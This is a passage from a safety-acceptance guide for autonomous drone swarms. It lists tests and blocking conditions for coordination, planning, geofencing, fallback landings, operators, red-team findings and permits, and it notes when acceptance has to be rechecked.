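| Coordination | Smallest separation at full swarm size, with each drone in turn sending false positions | Planned spacing tighter than in the tests |
| Planner | Comparison with a simple scheduler, on true and false reports | No working scheduler to fall back on |
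| Monitor and geofence | Stopping tests at full speed and in wind, and proof that no command can bypass the checks | Limits missing or different on any drone |
| Fallback | All ten recoveries started together, with time and battery to spare | A landing place under water or occupied, or too little charge to reach it |
| Operator | Response times with several urgent requests at once | An untrained operator or a stop control that fails its check |
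| Red team | Report by outsiders who knew the defences, and new tests of every repair | An open finding that could injure somebody |
| Permission | Risk assessment and authorisation for this type of flight | Any part of the mission outside their terms |

Once the drones are in the air, the same findings call for the kind of graded response described earlier.

Acceptance applies only to the swarm as tested. If the model file, autopilot version, radio or formation changes, the operator should recheck every acceptance result that depends on it. A published attack on a similar drone should also prompt a recheck of the results it affects. The operator should set an expiry date for the acceptance as well, because a red team's report reflects the tools attackers had when it was written.
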